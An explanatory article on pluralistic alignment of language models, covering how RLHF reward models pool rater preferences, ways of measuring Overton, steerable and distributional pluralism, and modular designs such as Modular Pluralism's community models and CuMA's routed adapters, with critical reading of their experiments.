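# Multi-model and modular architectures for pluralistic AI

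## What pluralistic AI is and the designs between one model and many

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reflect the differing values of many people or groups instead of one averaged preference. The work mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers in the field object that companies tune one model on the pooled judgments of many raters and use it to serve everybody. Some researchers think better training can solve the problem within a single model. Others would give different communities their own parts of a system, or separate systems.

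### How disagreement becomes a single score

During pretraining, a language model's developers run a vast body of text through it and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. At this stage the model does little except continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with the right name, then moves on to executive orders, gambling legislation and the numbering of calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, produces two sentences about George W. Bush and stops.

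That further training, known as post-training, starts with examples of questions and good answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a single number, how much people will like an answer. They adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its starting point. As Lambert stresses, RLHF is now only one component of post-training. Another is a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Contested moral and political questions have no checkable answers, so training on them still relies on human preferences.

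The pooling happens in the reward model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the scores r of two answers to the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer A to B. The formula then fits when r(A) exceeds r(B) by about 0.41. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters were wavering and each leaned slightly towards A, so the score does not distinguish the two cases. In effect, the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. Training then magnifies the gap. In the idealised optimum, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how hard the developers push towards high scores. If β is 10 and the two answers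 were equally likely at the start, A ends up about 58 times as likely as B. The model then gives the answer that 60% of raters preferred about 98% of the time.

With three or more answers, the one a pooled reward model ranks highest can be a compromise instead of the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue; the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red has the most pairwise wins across all five people, with 7 to blue's 6 and green's 2. Ranking by pairwise wins is called the Borda count, and under ideal conditions a pooled reward model ranks answers the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) stated this result for raters who differ in ways the data do not record. The rule favours answers that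 do tolerably well against most alternatives over answers that some people love and others hate. "Average" is a loose word for the result, because the rule doesn't compute a midpoint between opinions.

It also matters who the raters are. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that established the recipe. The paper describes aligning the model with a specific group, mostly the company's labellers and researchers, and does not claim to align it with "human values" more broadly.

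### Three kinds of pluralism, and how researchers measure them

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three of the things "reflecting many values" could mean. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

An answer with **Overton pluralism** shows the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. Such an answer would explain that some residents want a broad expansion, others want one with exemptions, perhaps for deliveries or disabled drivers, and others would keep the present access. **Steerable pluralism** means taking on a requested view. A model told to put access for people with limited mobility first reasons from that priority throughout, without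 reverting to its default. **Distributional pluralism** means matching the spread of views in a population. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour no change, the model should give those answers in those proportions when asked many times.

The three kinds of pluralism can require different answers. An Overton answer should include a reasonable view that 2% of people hold, but a distributionally faithful model would give that view in only 2% of its answers.

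The common measure for the Overton goal is value coverage, the percentage of the values relevant to a situation that an answer mentions, as judged by a text-entailment model, which estimates whether one passage implies another. If eight values are relevant and the answer mentions two, coverage is 25%. *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which attaches small community models to a large model, took its lists of relevant values from the Value Kaleidoscope dataset. Because an answer can gain coverage by rambling, Wu and Bodhwani would pair coverage with validity, the share of the views in the answer that people support.

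The measure also depends heavily on the judge. When *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) re-scored Modular Pluralism with two entailment models at the same threshold, one of its scores was 31.4 with the first and 60.3 with the second. Comparisons within one evaluation may still hold, but absolute percentages from different papers should not be compared. Some researchers avoid the automatic judge and ask people how far they agree with the model's statement, which is the other approach that *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) finds in the literature.

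Steering accuracy is the share of cases in which a steered model gives the right answer for the view in question. *Modular Pluralism* measured it with two tests. In the first, the model receives a value and a situation and classifies whether the value supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. In the second, it receives a demographic attribute and a survey question, and its answer counts as correct if its most probable option is also the most common one among real respondents with that attribute. The second test leaves out everyone in the group who disagrees with the most common answer. A change in output under steering is weak evidence of success by itself, because the model may have moved from its default to a stereotype. The steered answers should also be closer to the human data than the unsteered ones were.

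For the distributional goal the usual yardstick is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Call the human distribution P, the model's Q, and their midpoint M = ½(P + Q). Then

distance = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. With logarithms to base 2 the distance cannot exceed 1. If residents split 50/30/20 on the car-free streets and the model answers 90/10/0, the distance comes to about 0.42. One number can hide a good deal. In an example by Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model reverses them. The overall match is perfect and both groups are badly misrepresented.

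Sorensen and colleagues used this distance to compare models before and after alignment. On a survey of global opinion, the distance between Llama 2 13B and respondents in Japan rose from 0.40 to 0.55, and the distance between Gemma 7B and respondents in the US rose from 0.36 to 0.52. The two countries' own answers were only 0.26 apart, so every model in the comparison was further from either public than the two publics were from each other. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, although it is unclear whether the two versions compared were really from before and after alignment.

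These are old models, and later results are more mixed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied 13 models of the Olmo 3 family across 15 tasks and found that how much diversity the same post-training method removed depended on the training data. This is somewhat encouraging for efforts to fix a single model. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) reports a finding by Lake and colleagues that alignment makes a model's answers more alike but puts more perspectives into each one. The same training may therefore help with Overton pluralism and hurt distributional pluralism.

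### The range of designs

The proposals differ in how much of the system all groups share. The base model is the large general-purpose model that other parts are attached to or derived from.

| Design | What all groups share | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| One universal model | All the weights | Only the prompts and the answers |
| Adapters inside one model | The base model's original weights | Small sets of added weights |
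| Community models attached to a base model | The base model, which writes the final answer | Smaller models that supply it with comments |
| Jury | The question, the candidate answers and the aggregation rule | The models or simulated raters that judge |
| Market | The marketplace and its rules | Whole assistants, each aligned by its provider |
| Wholly separate systems | Nothing, by design | Training text, weights, developers and owners |

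The designs at the top of the table make a single model pluralistic through training or instruction. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains one model to give Overton answers without helper models. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) object in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that a single model underrepresents people no matter how much text it is trained on, partly because relying on one model means relying on one team of developers.

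An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while its original weights stay fixed. The usual kind, the low-rank (LoRA) adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the thin matrices might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together hold about 65,000. A base model can therefore carry dozens of adapters with little extra memory, and a router selects which of them handles a given input. In *CuMA* (2026), the router uses the user's demographic profile, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand".

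A community model is a smaller language model fine-tuned on one community's texts so that its output reflects that community's perspective. It can pass its contribution to the base model as ordinary text, so attaching one doesn't require access to the base model's weights. A jury instead represents different perspectives when judging outputs. Each person or group has its own reward model, and an aggregation rule combines the scores. RLHF also aggregates preferences, but its rule is implicit in the training formula, whereas a jury's designers have to choose theirs explicitly. Sorensen and colleagues describe an adjustable family of rules, ranging from taking the plain average of the jurors' scores to taking the lowest score.

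In all three designs, someone decides which groups get a component. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no weighting can recover a perspective missing from the components, and that under equal weights a perspective gains influence if its designers split it into two components. A market leaves the choice to users, who pick among assistants from competing providers, so no one has to combine the assistants. These assistants may all derive from the same base model, which wholly separate systems would not share.

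### What counts as a separable part

Advocates of the divided designs often promise communities control, but whether a design delivers it depends on what kind of part the community gets. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes modules, which developers can update without affecting the rest of the network, from the function that routes inputs to them and the function that combines their outputs. It also reports evidence that ordinary networks do not reliably reuse the same sub-network for similar tasks, so designers who want separation will probably have to build it in.

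The engineering definition of a separable part is not enough for pluralism, because one company could own every module. Here, a part counts as separable only if an outsider can identify it as the component that carries a community's values, someone can replace it without disturbing how the system works for everybody else, and someone other than the base model's owner controls it.

The third question separates many of the designs. Pfeiffer and colleagues count even a hand-written prompt as a module, and a prompt is easy to find and swap, but a company that writes the prompts for its own chatbot gives no community control over them. An adapter on the company's servers doesn't give a community control either, unless the community can change or withdraw it. A learned router also raises doubts about the first question, because routing by profile doesn't guarantee that a given adapter belongs to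 one community.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) shows that a system can meet the whole test, at least for data. Data owners train their own modules without sharing their texts, and an operator can include or leave out any module at the time of use without retraining. Adding these modules improved performance by an average of 41% over the module trained only on public data. But the modules hold knowledge of subject areas, and whether a module can hold a community's values as well as it holds the content of documents is a harder question.

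### Diverse values or diverse technology

Much of the field assumes a single shared system. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), for example, defines pluralistic alignment as the capacity to handle conflicting value systems "within a single AI framework". The philosopher Yuk Hui, in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), instead calls for a technical reality that sustains "technodiversity", which *Culture in the Code* (2026) explains as a variety of technological paths grounded in different cosmologies. On that view, a single architecture still counts as one technology, however many adapters it has.

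Mushkani (2026) raises a more moderate version of the worry in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, arguing that diverse outputs can rest on a single fixed set of categories. In one case, a project on images of public spaces, 30 community organisations took part over two years and produced 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and majority voting turned judgments on those criteria into simple preferences between pairs of images. The resulting model won more comparisons against the original than it lost, but many were neutral, and a neutral verdict may well conceal a disagreement that the format could not record. Mushkani proposes giving the people affected a say over the categories and the voting rule. That does not obviously require separate technology, and it would be a demanding condition for any design in the table.

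On the other side, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines objections to using one algorithm for all decisions in a domain such as hiring or lending. It concludes that the common objections fail and that the better ones, including the loss of information when every decision-maker relies on the same algorithm, are not decisive. A single algorithm is also more consistent. It is debatable how far these arguments apply to chatbots, since a lender's algorithm returns a decision, while a chatbot also supplies the terms in which people discuss the question. The two camps would disagree less if they knew how much of a model's outlook comes from the shared base and how much an attached part can change.

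## Plugging community models into a large base model

A community that finds its views missing from a closed model has no access to the model's weights. It can ask the company that owns the model to retrain it, or it can build a community model and connect it from outside. The best-known version of the second approach is *Modular Pluralism*, which researchers at the University of Washington and New York University published in November 2024. Most of its design follows from the assumption that outsiders can query the base model but not alter it.

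### The case for adding a part

Some companies have sold fine-tuning as a service, in which customers upload examples and the company trains a private copy of its model on them. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve version. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring, organisations that had never used the service lost access in May 2026, and no customer will be able to start a new training job from 6 January 2027. Existing copies will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, a date it set in October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A community that had trained such a copy would lose it when OpenAI decided to retire the underlying model. Whoever trains a separate community model keeps it and can attach it to the next base model or to a competitor's.

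The other practical argument is that retraining a very large model every time someone notices a neglected community is expensive. *Modular Pluralism* instead proposes training one more small model and leaving the rest of the system unchanged, and it reports some success in adding Asian and African community models this way.

Feng and colleagues argue more broadly in *When One LLM Drools* that a single large language model (LLM) underrepresents data, skills and people, and that further training is a poor remedy in each case. Training text is a snapshot that goes out of date and contains far more text in large languages than in small ones. Developers can gather more, but frequent retraining is expensive, and some of the missing text is private or under copyright, so they shouldn't use it. For skills, training a model to fix one weakness can damage something it used to do well, which researchers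 call catastrophic forgetting. As for people, the teams behind the leading models have little incentive to serve communities that bring in no obvious profit.

The argument about people matters most for pluralism, but it doesn't show that a determined company couldn't represent neglected communities within one model. Feng and colleagues doubt that more text would help, because models trained on the web's enormous range of opinion still favour the majority view. That is evidence against scale as a remedy, but not against training a single model to lay out several views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does. Feng and colleagues concede that some future method might fix a single model, and rely on the benefits that collaboration between models already shows. In the version published in July 2026, they still maintain that further training cannot easily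 close the gaps.

They also consider whether communities could collaborate on one shared model by contributing text, rating answers or training separate pieces of the network. They agree this is possible, but note that people already share finished models (the hosting site Hugging Face listed more than 1.2 million in January 2025), while the companies able to run a joint project have competitive reasons to keep their development closed. This limited point seems right, since an outsider can start on a separate model today but would need the company's cooperation to start on a joint one.

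The outsider still has to be able to train a model, and Feng and colleagues admit that people who are already underrepresented are especially unlikely to be able to do so. They suggest an automated agent that would take a few sentences of feedback, find data, train a component and publish it on the users' behalf. This would make contributing much easier, but a community that supplied only the feedback would have limited control over the resulting component.

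### Four levels of collaboration

*When One LLM Drools* sorts the ways in which models can work together by what passes between them.

| Level | What the models exchange | What an outsider needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Little or nothing; the system picks a model to answer | Permission to send queries | A router sends medical questions to a medical model |
| Text | Written text | Permission to send queries | Models debate, or one comments on a question for another |
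| Logit | Probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) | Those probabilities, and usually a shared vocabulary | Several models jointly choose each token |
| Weight | The parameters themselves | The weights, often of models with the same architecture | Developers merge several models into one |

An API (application programming interface) lets outside software send queries to a model. Besides routing, the API level includes cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and the system passes the question to a stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. At the text level, one model's output becomes part of another's input. This works with closed models and leaves a readable record, but a mistake in one model's text can carry over into the next.

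Logit-level methods often multiply the probabilities of several "expert" models, so a token scores highly only if every expert gives it a high probability. This is a poor fit for pluralism. Suppose two communities choose among three policies, and one gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 while the other gives 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80. Multiplying and rescaling gives the middle policy about 69% and each community's favourite about 15%, even though both communities gave the middle policy only 0.19. Modular Pluralism instead averages the probabilities, which gives 40.5%, 19% and 40.5% and preserves the disagreement.

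The levels also differ in how easily a community's contribution can be separated from the rest. Anyone can read a written comment, trace it to the model that produced it and delete it. Merging weights spreads each contribution through shared parameters, which makes it hard to remove. An adapter is an exception because it can stay in a separate file. Feng and colleagues list clean boundaries between components as an open problem, especially at the weight level.

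Unfortunately, weight-level collaboration also tends to perform best. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 collaboration methods on 11 datasets, using pools of three small open models. Weight-level methods averaged 60.1 out of 100, against 53.5 for all methods, although several text-level methods were also among the strongest. Collaboration of some kind beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings. Performance also rose as the pool changed from eight copies of one model to eight different models.

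This gives advocates of community models only a little encouragement. The 11 datasets covered question answering, mathematics, reasoning, safety, coding and instruction-following, and none tested whose values an answer reflects. Knowledge Card, the method in the comparison that looks most like Modular Pluralism, has every model write a paragraph of background before one model answers. It scored lower on average than the best single model in both pools (47.1 against 54.9, and 53.4 against 58.2). Extra paragraphs can evidently make answers worse when a question has a right answer. They may be more useful when it doesn't, but showing that would take separate evidence.

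### How Modular Pluralism builds an answer

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, separately on six bodies of text. Three came from news outlets and three from social media, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning in each group. They trained the models only to predict the next word, without ratings or examples of good answers. They used LoRA adapters, so all six community models share Mistral's original weights. They made a single pass through each body of text, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of one millionth, which is very low for LoRA. The six models may therefore have changed little from the original.

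Training adapters on a community's text seems to capture its vocabulary and mood more easily than whatever makes it distinctive. *RedditPersona* (2026) describes adapters for a 3-billion-parameter IBM model, trained on text from Reddit communities. The adapters cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16–34%, and brought the emotional tone of the output three to four times closer to that of the real text. But a classifier that had to identify which of ten communities an adapter was imitating scored 0.262 at best, or 2.6 times chance.

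Each question goes to all six community models, and each model writes a comment. The next step depends on the kind of pluralism the user wants.

For an Overton answer, the system adds all the community models' comments to the question, and the base model uses them to write a response. One of the paper's worked examples is the proposal to take down 4chan, an anonymous message board notorious for harassment and conspiracy theories. The comments include the arguments that the owners of a private platform may remove what they like, that a takedown would violate the free-speech principles beneath all democratic societies, that users would move somewhere more hidden, and that the matter should be left to the authorities and established legal procedure. The base model's summary calls a takedown a possible "positive step", then raises free speech, the discretion of private platforms and the risk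 of backfiring. The summary is fair and broader than most people would write, but it reduces the flat claim about democracy to a concern and omits legal procedure.

The community models do less well in the other worked example, which is about putting an injured animal out of its misery. None of their six comments opposes euthanasia in principle. The base model added, unprompted, the view that humans have no right to decide when an animal's life should end.

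Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, object to the single polished voice of chatbots in general. They argue that it spares users the effort of comparing perspectives and makes one answer look complete. They propose showing several personas side by side, usually all run on the same underlying model. Modular Pluralism could do something similar without extra computation, since its community models already write separate comments. Showing these directly would also avoid the softening that comes with a summary. It is unclear whether users would read six comments, and Ghosh and colleagues call for studies of this.

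For a steerable answer, the base model reads the comments, picks the one that best reflects the requested value or group, and uses it to write a response. The request can be anything from "free speech" to a religion or an income bracket, but the model always chooses from the same six comments. It must pick one even if none of them suits the requested group, such as low-income Hindus.

The distributional mode is for questions with fixed options, such as survey items. The base model answers the question once for each comment, seeing only that comment, and the system records the probability it gives to every option. It then takes a weighted average:

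d = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the base model's distribution over the options given comment i, and wᵢ is the weight of community i, with the weights adding up to 1. The community models supply only the comments, not distributions of their own. If the comments had no effect on the base model, all the dᵢ would be the same and the weights would make no difference.

The researchers also tested a simpler variant that routes each query to one community model. The base model reads a short description of each community model and chooses one to comment. The paper calls this a mixture of experts, a term that more often refers to routing between layers inside a single network. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which used both designs as points of comparison, says the chosen model's reply can also go straight to the user. Routing needs fewer model calls, but the result depends on the base model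 choosing well. In the 2024 experiments, routing was sometimes worse than no help. ChatGPT correctly gave a particular group's most common survey answer 53.1% of the time unaided and 46.0% with routing.

### What the weights decide

Suppose three communities answer a yes-or-no question, and after reading their comments the base model says yes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the combined probability is

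0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.53.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64.

Changing the weights changes the combined probability even when no community changes its view. Moving a tenth of the total weight from the third community to the first always adds 0.07, because their probabilities differ by 0.7. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would give 0.43, and a system that reported only the likelier answer would switch from yes to no.

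Whoever sets the weights makes a value choice, even when the weights come from population figures. *Modular Pluralism* gives the example of weighting by the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, which leaves out everyone who isn't registered to vote. Counting all adults, or the people a decision affects, would give different weights. Equal weights are also a value choice, because they give a small community as much influence as a large one. The formula at least makes the weights explicit, so an operator can publish them. Publishing the separate distributions as well would show whether 0.53 reflects a sharp division or three undecided communities.

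The averaging requires the base model's token probabilities, which some of the newest closed models don't provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's interface for using Claude models through OpenAI's software, documented in *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, ignores these requests and always returns an empty token-probability field.

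An outsider could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. With 100 repetitions, an estimate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, and six communities would need 600 queries for one question. That is feasible for a survey but hardly for a conversation. This problem doesn't affect the Overton and steerable modes, which need only text.

### The 2024 experiments

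The researchers tried the method on six base models: three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT. They tested each before and after alignment. For ChatGPT, they used davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo, though they were not certain that one derives from the other. Newer models have since superseded all of them, and OpenAI scheduled both of its models for shutdown in autumn 2026, so outsiders can't readily repeat that part of the work. The researchers compared the method with the base model on its own, the base model with an added instruction to reflect diverse values, and the routing variant.

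There were six tasks, drawn from four datasets.

| Goal | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Mention the values relevant to 3,132 situations (Value Kaleidoscope) | 68.5% average gain in value coverage |
| Overton | Write the more pluralistic of two answers; five people judged 100 pairs and GPT-4 judged 600 | Higher win rate than all three alternatives |
| Steerable | Decide whether a value supports or opposes an action, or could do either, in 21,840 cases (Value Kaleidoscope) | Up to 23.8% better balanced accuracy than the next-best method |
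| Steerable | Give a US group's most common answer to 22,378 survey questions (OpinionQA) | 8.9% better average accuracy than the strongest alternative |
| Distributional | Be certain in clear moral cases and evenly split in ambiguous ones (MoralChoice) | 16.1% lower distance from the target than the strongest alternative |
| Distributional | Match national answers to 28,763 survey questions (GlobalOpinionQA) | 14.9% lower distance from national opinion |

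These percentages are relative, so some gains sound larger than they are. For example, adding community models to the aligned version of Llama 2 13B raised its coverage of the relevant values from 17.1% to 29.4%. That is a 72% gain, but most of the values were still left out. The benefit also depended on the base model. Coverage rose from 19.3% to 36.3% for the 70B version but fell slightly, from 16.8% to 15.0%, for the 7B version. That makes sense if the base model mainly summarises, because a weak model summarises badly. The researchers found that the instruction to reflect diverse values gave unstable results, often a stiff "on the one hand, on the other" template. Later tests have cast doubt on the advantage over prompting.

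The steering results are more uneven than the table suggests. On the three-way task, community models raised the balanced accuracy of the aligned Llama 2 13B from 33.0%, which is chance level, to 56.0%. Some of that improvement may only reflect the model becoming able to do the task. ChatGPT is a better test, and its balanced accuracy also rose, from 53.9% to 68.7%. But when the researchers removed the "either" cases, ChatGPT got 85.1% right with the diversity instruction and 85.5% with six community models, which is no real difference. On the US surveys, the method helped most with political party, where accuracy rose by 12.8%, as one would expect given that the community models came from politically sorted media.

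The national results also depend on who is in the pool. The distance to public opinion fell by 25.8% for the United States and by 9.3% for Nigeria, the largest and smallest gains among the seven countries that the paper breaks out. The researchers attribute the gap to their training text, which came mostly from American news and Reddit. Even the 9.3% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it averages the results for Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT, each before and after alignment. In one of those four cases, the unaligned Llama model, the distance to Nigerian opinion rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Simply telling that model it was from Nigeria, along with the diversity instruction, lowered the distance to 0.260.

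The experiment used equal weights by default, so the left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning models each supplied a third of the average, whether the country was Japan, Nigeria or the United States. The only information about the country was a sentence in the prompt. The experiment therefore tested the averaging but not the population weights that are supposed to make it representative.

It also leaves open why the averaging worked. Aligned models tend to be overconfident on survey questions, putting nearly all their probability on one option. Averaging six of their answers will usually spread the probability out and bring it closer to the answers of a divided public, even if the six comments represent no one in particular. The researchers noticed this risk and point out that the unaligned ChatGPT also moved closer to national opinion, while on a related survey the spread of its answers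 hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that spreading alone doesn't explain everything. For aligned models the question is still open, because none of the three comparisons averaged several answers. A simple control would be to give the base model six comments from the original Mistral model, with no community training, and average the resulting answers.

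## Community adapters and routing inside one model

Modular Pluralism's community models only supply text, whereas adapters change the base model's computation. *CuMA*, by researchers at Southeast University in China and ByteDance, makes the most detailed argument for using adapters this way, which is that conflicting values need separate weights but not separate models.

### The case for separate weights

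During training, each example yields a gradient, the direction in which to adjust every weight slightly so that the desired answer becomes more likely. If one group's examples push a weight up and another's push it down, the adjustments partly cancel, and the weight may settle at a value that suits neither group. CuMA calls this gradient interference. To reduce it, CuMA sends conflicting groups to different adapters and leaves what the groups share, such as grammar and arithmetic, in the base model's frozen weights.

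The trained system divides its work roughly this way. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, different demographic groups activated the same adapters 76.4% of the time. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of beliefs and values, the overlap fell to 18.2%.

A small version of CuMA used only slightly more memory than the same base model with a single adapter (16.2 GB versus 15.4 GB), but it took longer to produce the first token (about 125 milliseconds versus 46).

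### How CuMA handles a question

Suppose the user is a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand. A small embedding model, which stays fixed throughout, turns a sentence describing the user into a list of 1,024 numbers, e_d. Similar profiles get similar numbers. For each token, the router then computes

s = W_r[h ⊕ e_d]

Here h is the base model's internal representation of the token at a given layer, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The symbol ⊕ means joining two lists end to end, so the router receives information about both the question and the person asking it. W_r is a matrix of weights that the router learns in training, though the implementation replaces it with a small two-layer network. The result, s, contains eight scores, one for each adapter.

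The router keeps the two adapters with the highest scores and ignores the other six. It converts the two scores into shares that add up to 1:

gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ))

With scores of 2 and 1, the shares are about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is then

h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

W₀ is one of the base model's frozen weight matrices. Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two thin matrices of adapter i. Aᵢ compresses h to 64 numbers, and Bᵢ expands the result to the size the layer needs. The system adds the two chosen adapters' corrections, each weighted by its share, to W₀'s output.

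The adapters and the router learn together, first from examples of the right answer and then, for open-ended tasks, from preferences between answers. A small penalty discourages the router from sending everything to a few adapters.

Sixty-five countries share eight adapters, and the router's choice of adapter can change with every token and layer, so no adapter is dedicated to one country or religious group, such as Thailand or Buddhists. When the researchers averaged the router's choices by country, the countries formed clusters that resemble a well-known map of world cultures, including an African-Islamic group and a Confucian one. These clusters don't make any adapter a separable part of the model.

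### The mean collapse theorem

*CuMA* supports its design with a theorem about what happens without separate weights. Imagine that people's values lie along a line and that two equally large groups form bell curves around −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Now fit a single bell curve to everybody by minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which amounts to making the observed data as probable as possible. In general, the best centre is

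μ* = π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂

where π₁ and π₂ are the groups' shares of the population and μ₁ and μ₂ their centres. In the example μ* is 0, a position that hardly anyone holds. The fitted curve also has to stretch to reach both groups, so its variance rises from 1 to 10. The paper calls this mean collapse.

The harm depends on how far apart the groups are. If their centres are δ standard deviations apart, the density of people at the midpoint is about 2e^(−δ²/8) times the density at either centre, which is 2% when δ is 6. When δ is 2 or less, the two curves merge into a single hump and the midpoint is the most common position. For the theorem, *CuMA* assumes but does not measure a gap so large that δ² is far greater than the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation. With 4,096 dimensions, δ would have to be well above 64.

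A more serious problem is the assumption of a single bell curve. A language model that answers a multiple-choice question can put 50% on the first option, 50% on the last and nothing in between. It can also give different answers to different people if the prompt describes them. If d is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the formula μ = μ₁ + d(μ₂ − μ₁) gives both groups' centres exactly, with one shared set of weights. In the paper's proof that routing solves the problem, CuMA's estimator receives d but the ordinary model's doesn't. The proof therefore shows that knowing who is asking helps, but not that separate weights do.

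So it matters which competing methods saw the user's profile. According to the paper's appendix, each training example for the World Values task consists of a profile, a question and the answer options, with the profile in the system prompt. The appendix makes no exception for the baselines, so the fine-tuned ones almost certainly saw the profile, although the paper never confirms this for each method. The untrained baseline presumably didn't, since adding a profile would turn it into persona prompting. The theorem doesn't describe the fine-tuned baselines if they had the profile, and the comparison was unfair if they didn't.

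Other experiments suggest that shared weights can serve many groups well. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained a single adapter on the answers of 22 American groups, naming the group in the prompt and minimising the same divergence that the theorem uses. On new topics, the distance between predicted and real answers was 32–46% smaller than with the best baseline. Their smallest model improved for all 22 groups. It also reproduced the pattern of disagreement between people with different levels of education, so it was not just predicting an American average. However, groups within one country may conflict less than countries do.

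Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared separate and shared adapters directly in *CoCoA*, though they studied foods, names and places rather than values. After "A representative Korean dessert drink", for instance, a model should prefer the Korean drink sikhye to espresso. Before adapter training, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the Western item higher in 36.4% of comparisons. Separate adapters for ten language settings cut this to 15.2%, and one adapter for all ten cut it to 17.2%, so the shared adapter achieved about 91% of the improvement. When the sentence contained no cultural cue, the shared adapter preferred the Western item 56.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the separate adapters and an ideal of 50%. Some of that difference came from a training setting that the researchers had adjusted only for the separate adapters. Sharing weights across cultures evidently doesn't always cause interference,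 though opposed moral views may be harder to combine than associations with foods, names and places.

### What the experiments found

CuMA's results are better than its theory. In the main test, the model predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey from their profiles. The test used 500,000 answers, split 10 to 1 between training and testing. The researchers also computed the earth mover's distance between the predicted and human answer distributions, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale to turn one into the other, so lower is better.

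| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.42% | 0.3967 |
| Persona prompting | 37.06% | 0.3105 |
| One LoRA adapter | 34.30% | 0.2537 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.25% | 0.2205 |
| HydraLoRA (several adapters, no profile in the router) | 46.50% | 0.2350 |
| CuMA | 50.46% | 0.1870 |

The single-adapter result looks suspiciously weak. After training, the model with one adapter was less accurate than the untrained model with a persona prompt. The adapter had less than a tenth of CuMA's trainable weights, and the learning rate the paper lists for Llama is low for an adapter. Full fine-tuning is a fairer comparison, and CuMA still beat it by about five points. Its lead was almost the same with a second base model, Qwen3-8B.

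The researchers then removed parts of the Qwen version to see which ones mattered. Removing the profile from the router but keeping it in the prompt lowered accuracy from 50.64% to 47.08%. The distance rose only from 0.1876 to 0.1965, still better than the 0.2228 of full fine-tuning. When they also removed the penalty for overusing a few adapters, the distance rose to 0.2657. Spreading the work across adapters therefore seems to improve the distribution of answers more than giving the router the profile does. Another test removed h from the router and produced a large drop, but it also removed the profile from the prompt, so the result is hard to interpret.

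Separation has a real but modest benefit. The best evidence comes from a version that mixed all eight adapters for every token instead of choosing two. It had the same components and information, but its accuracy was 2.56 points lower and its distance rose to 0.2269.

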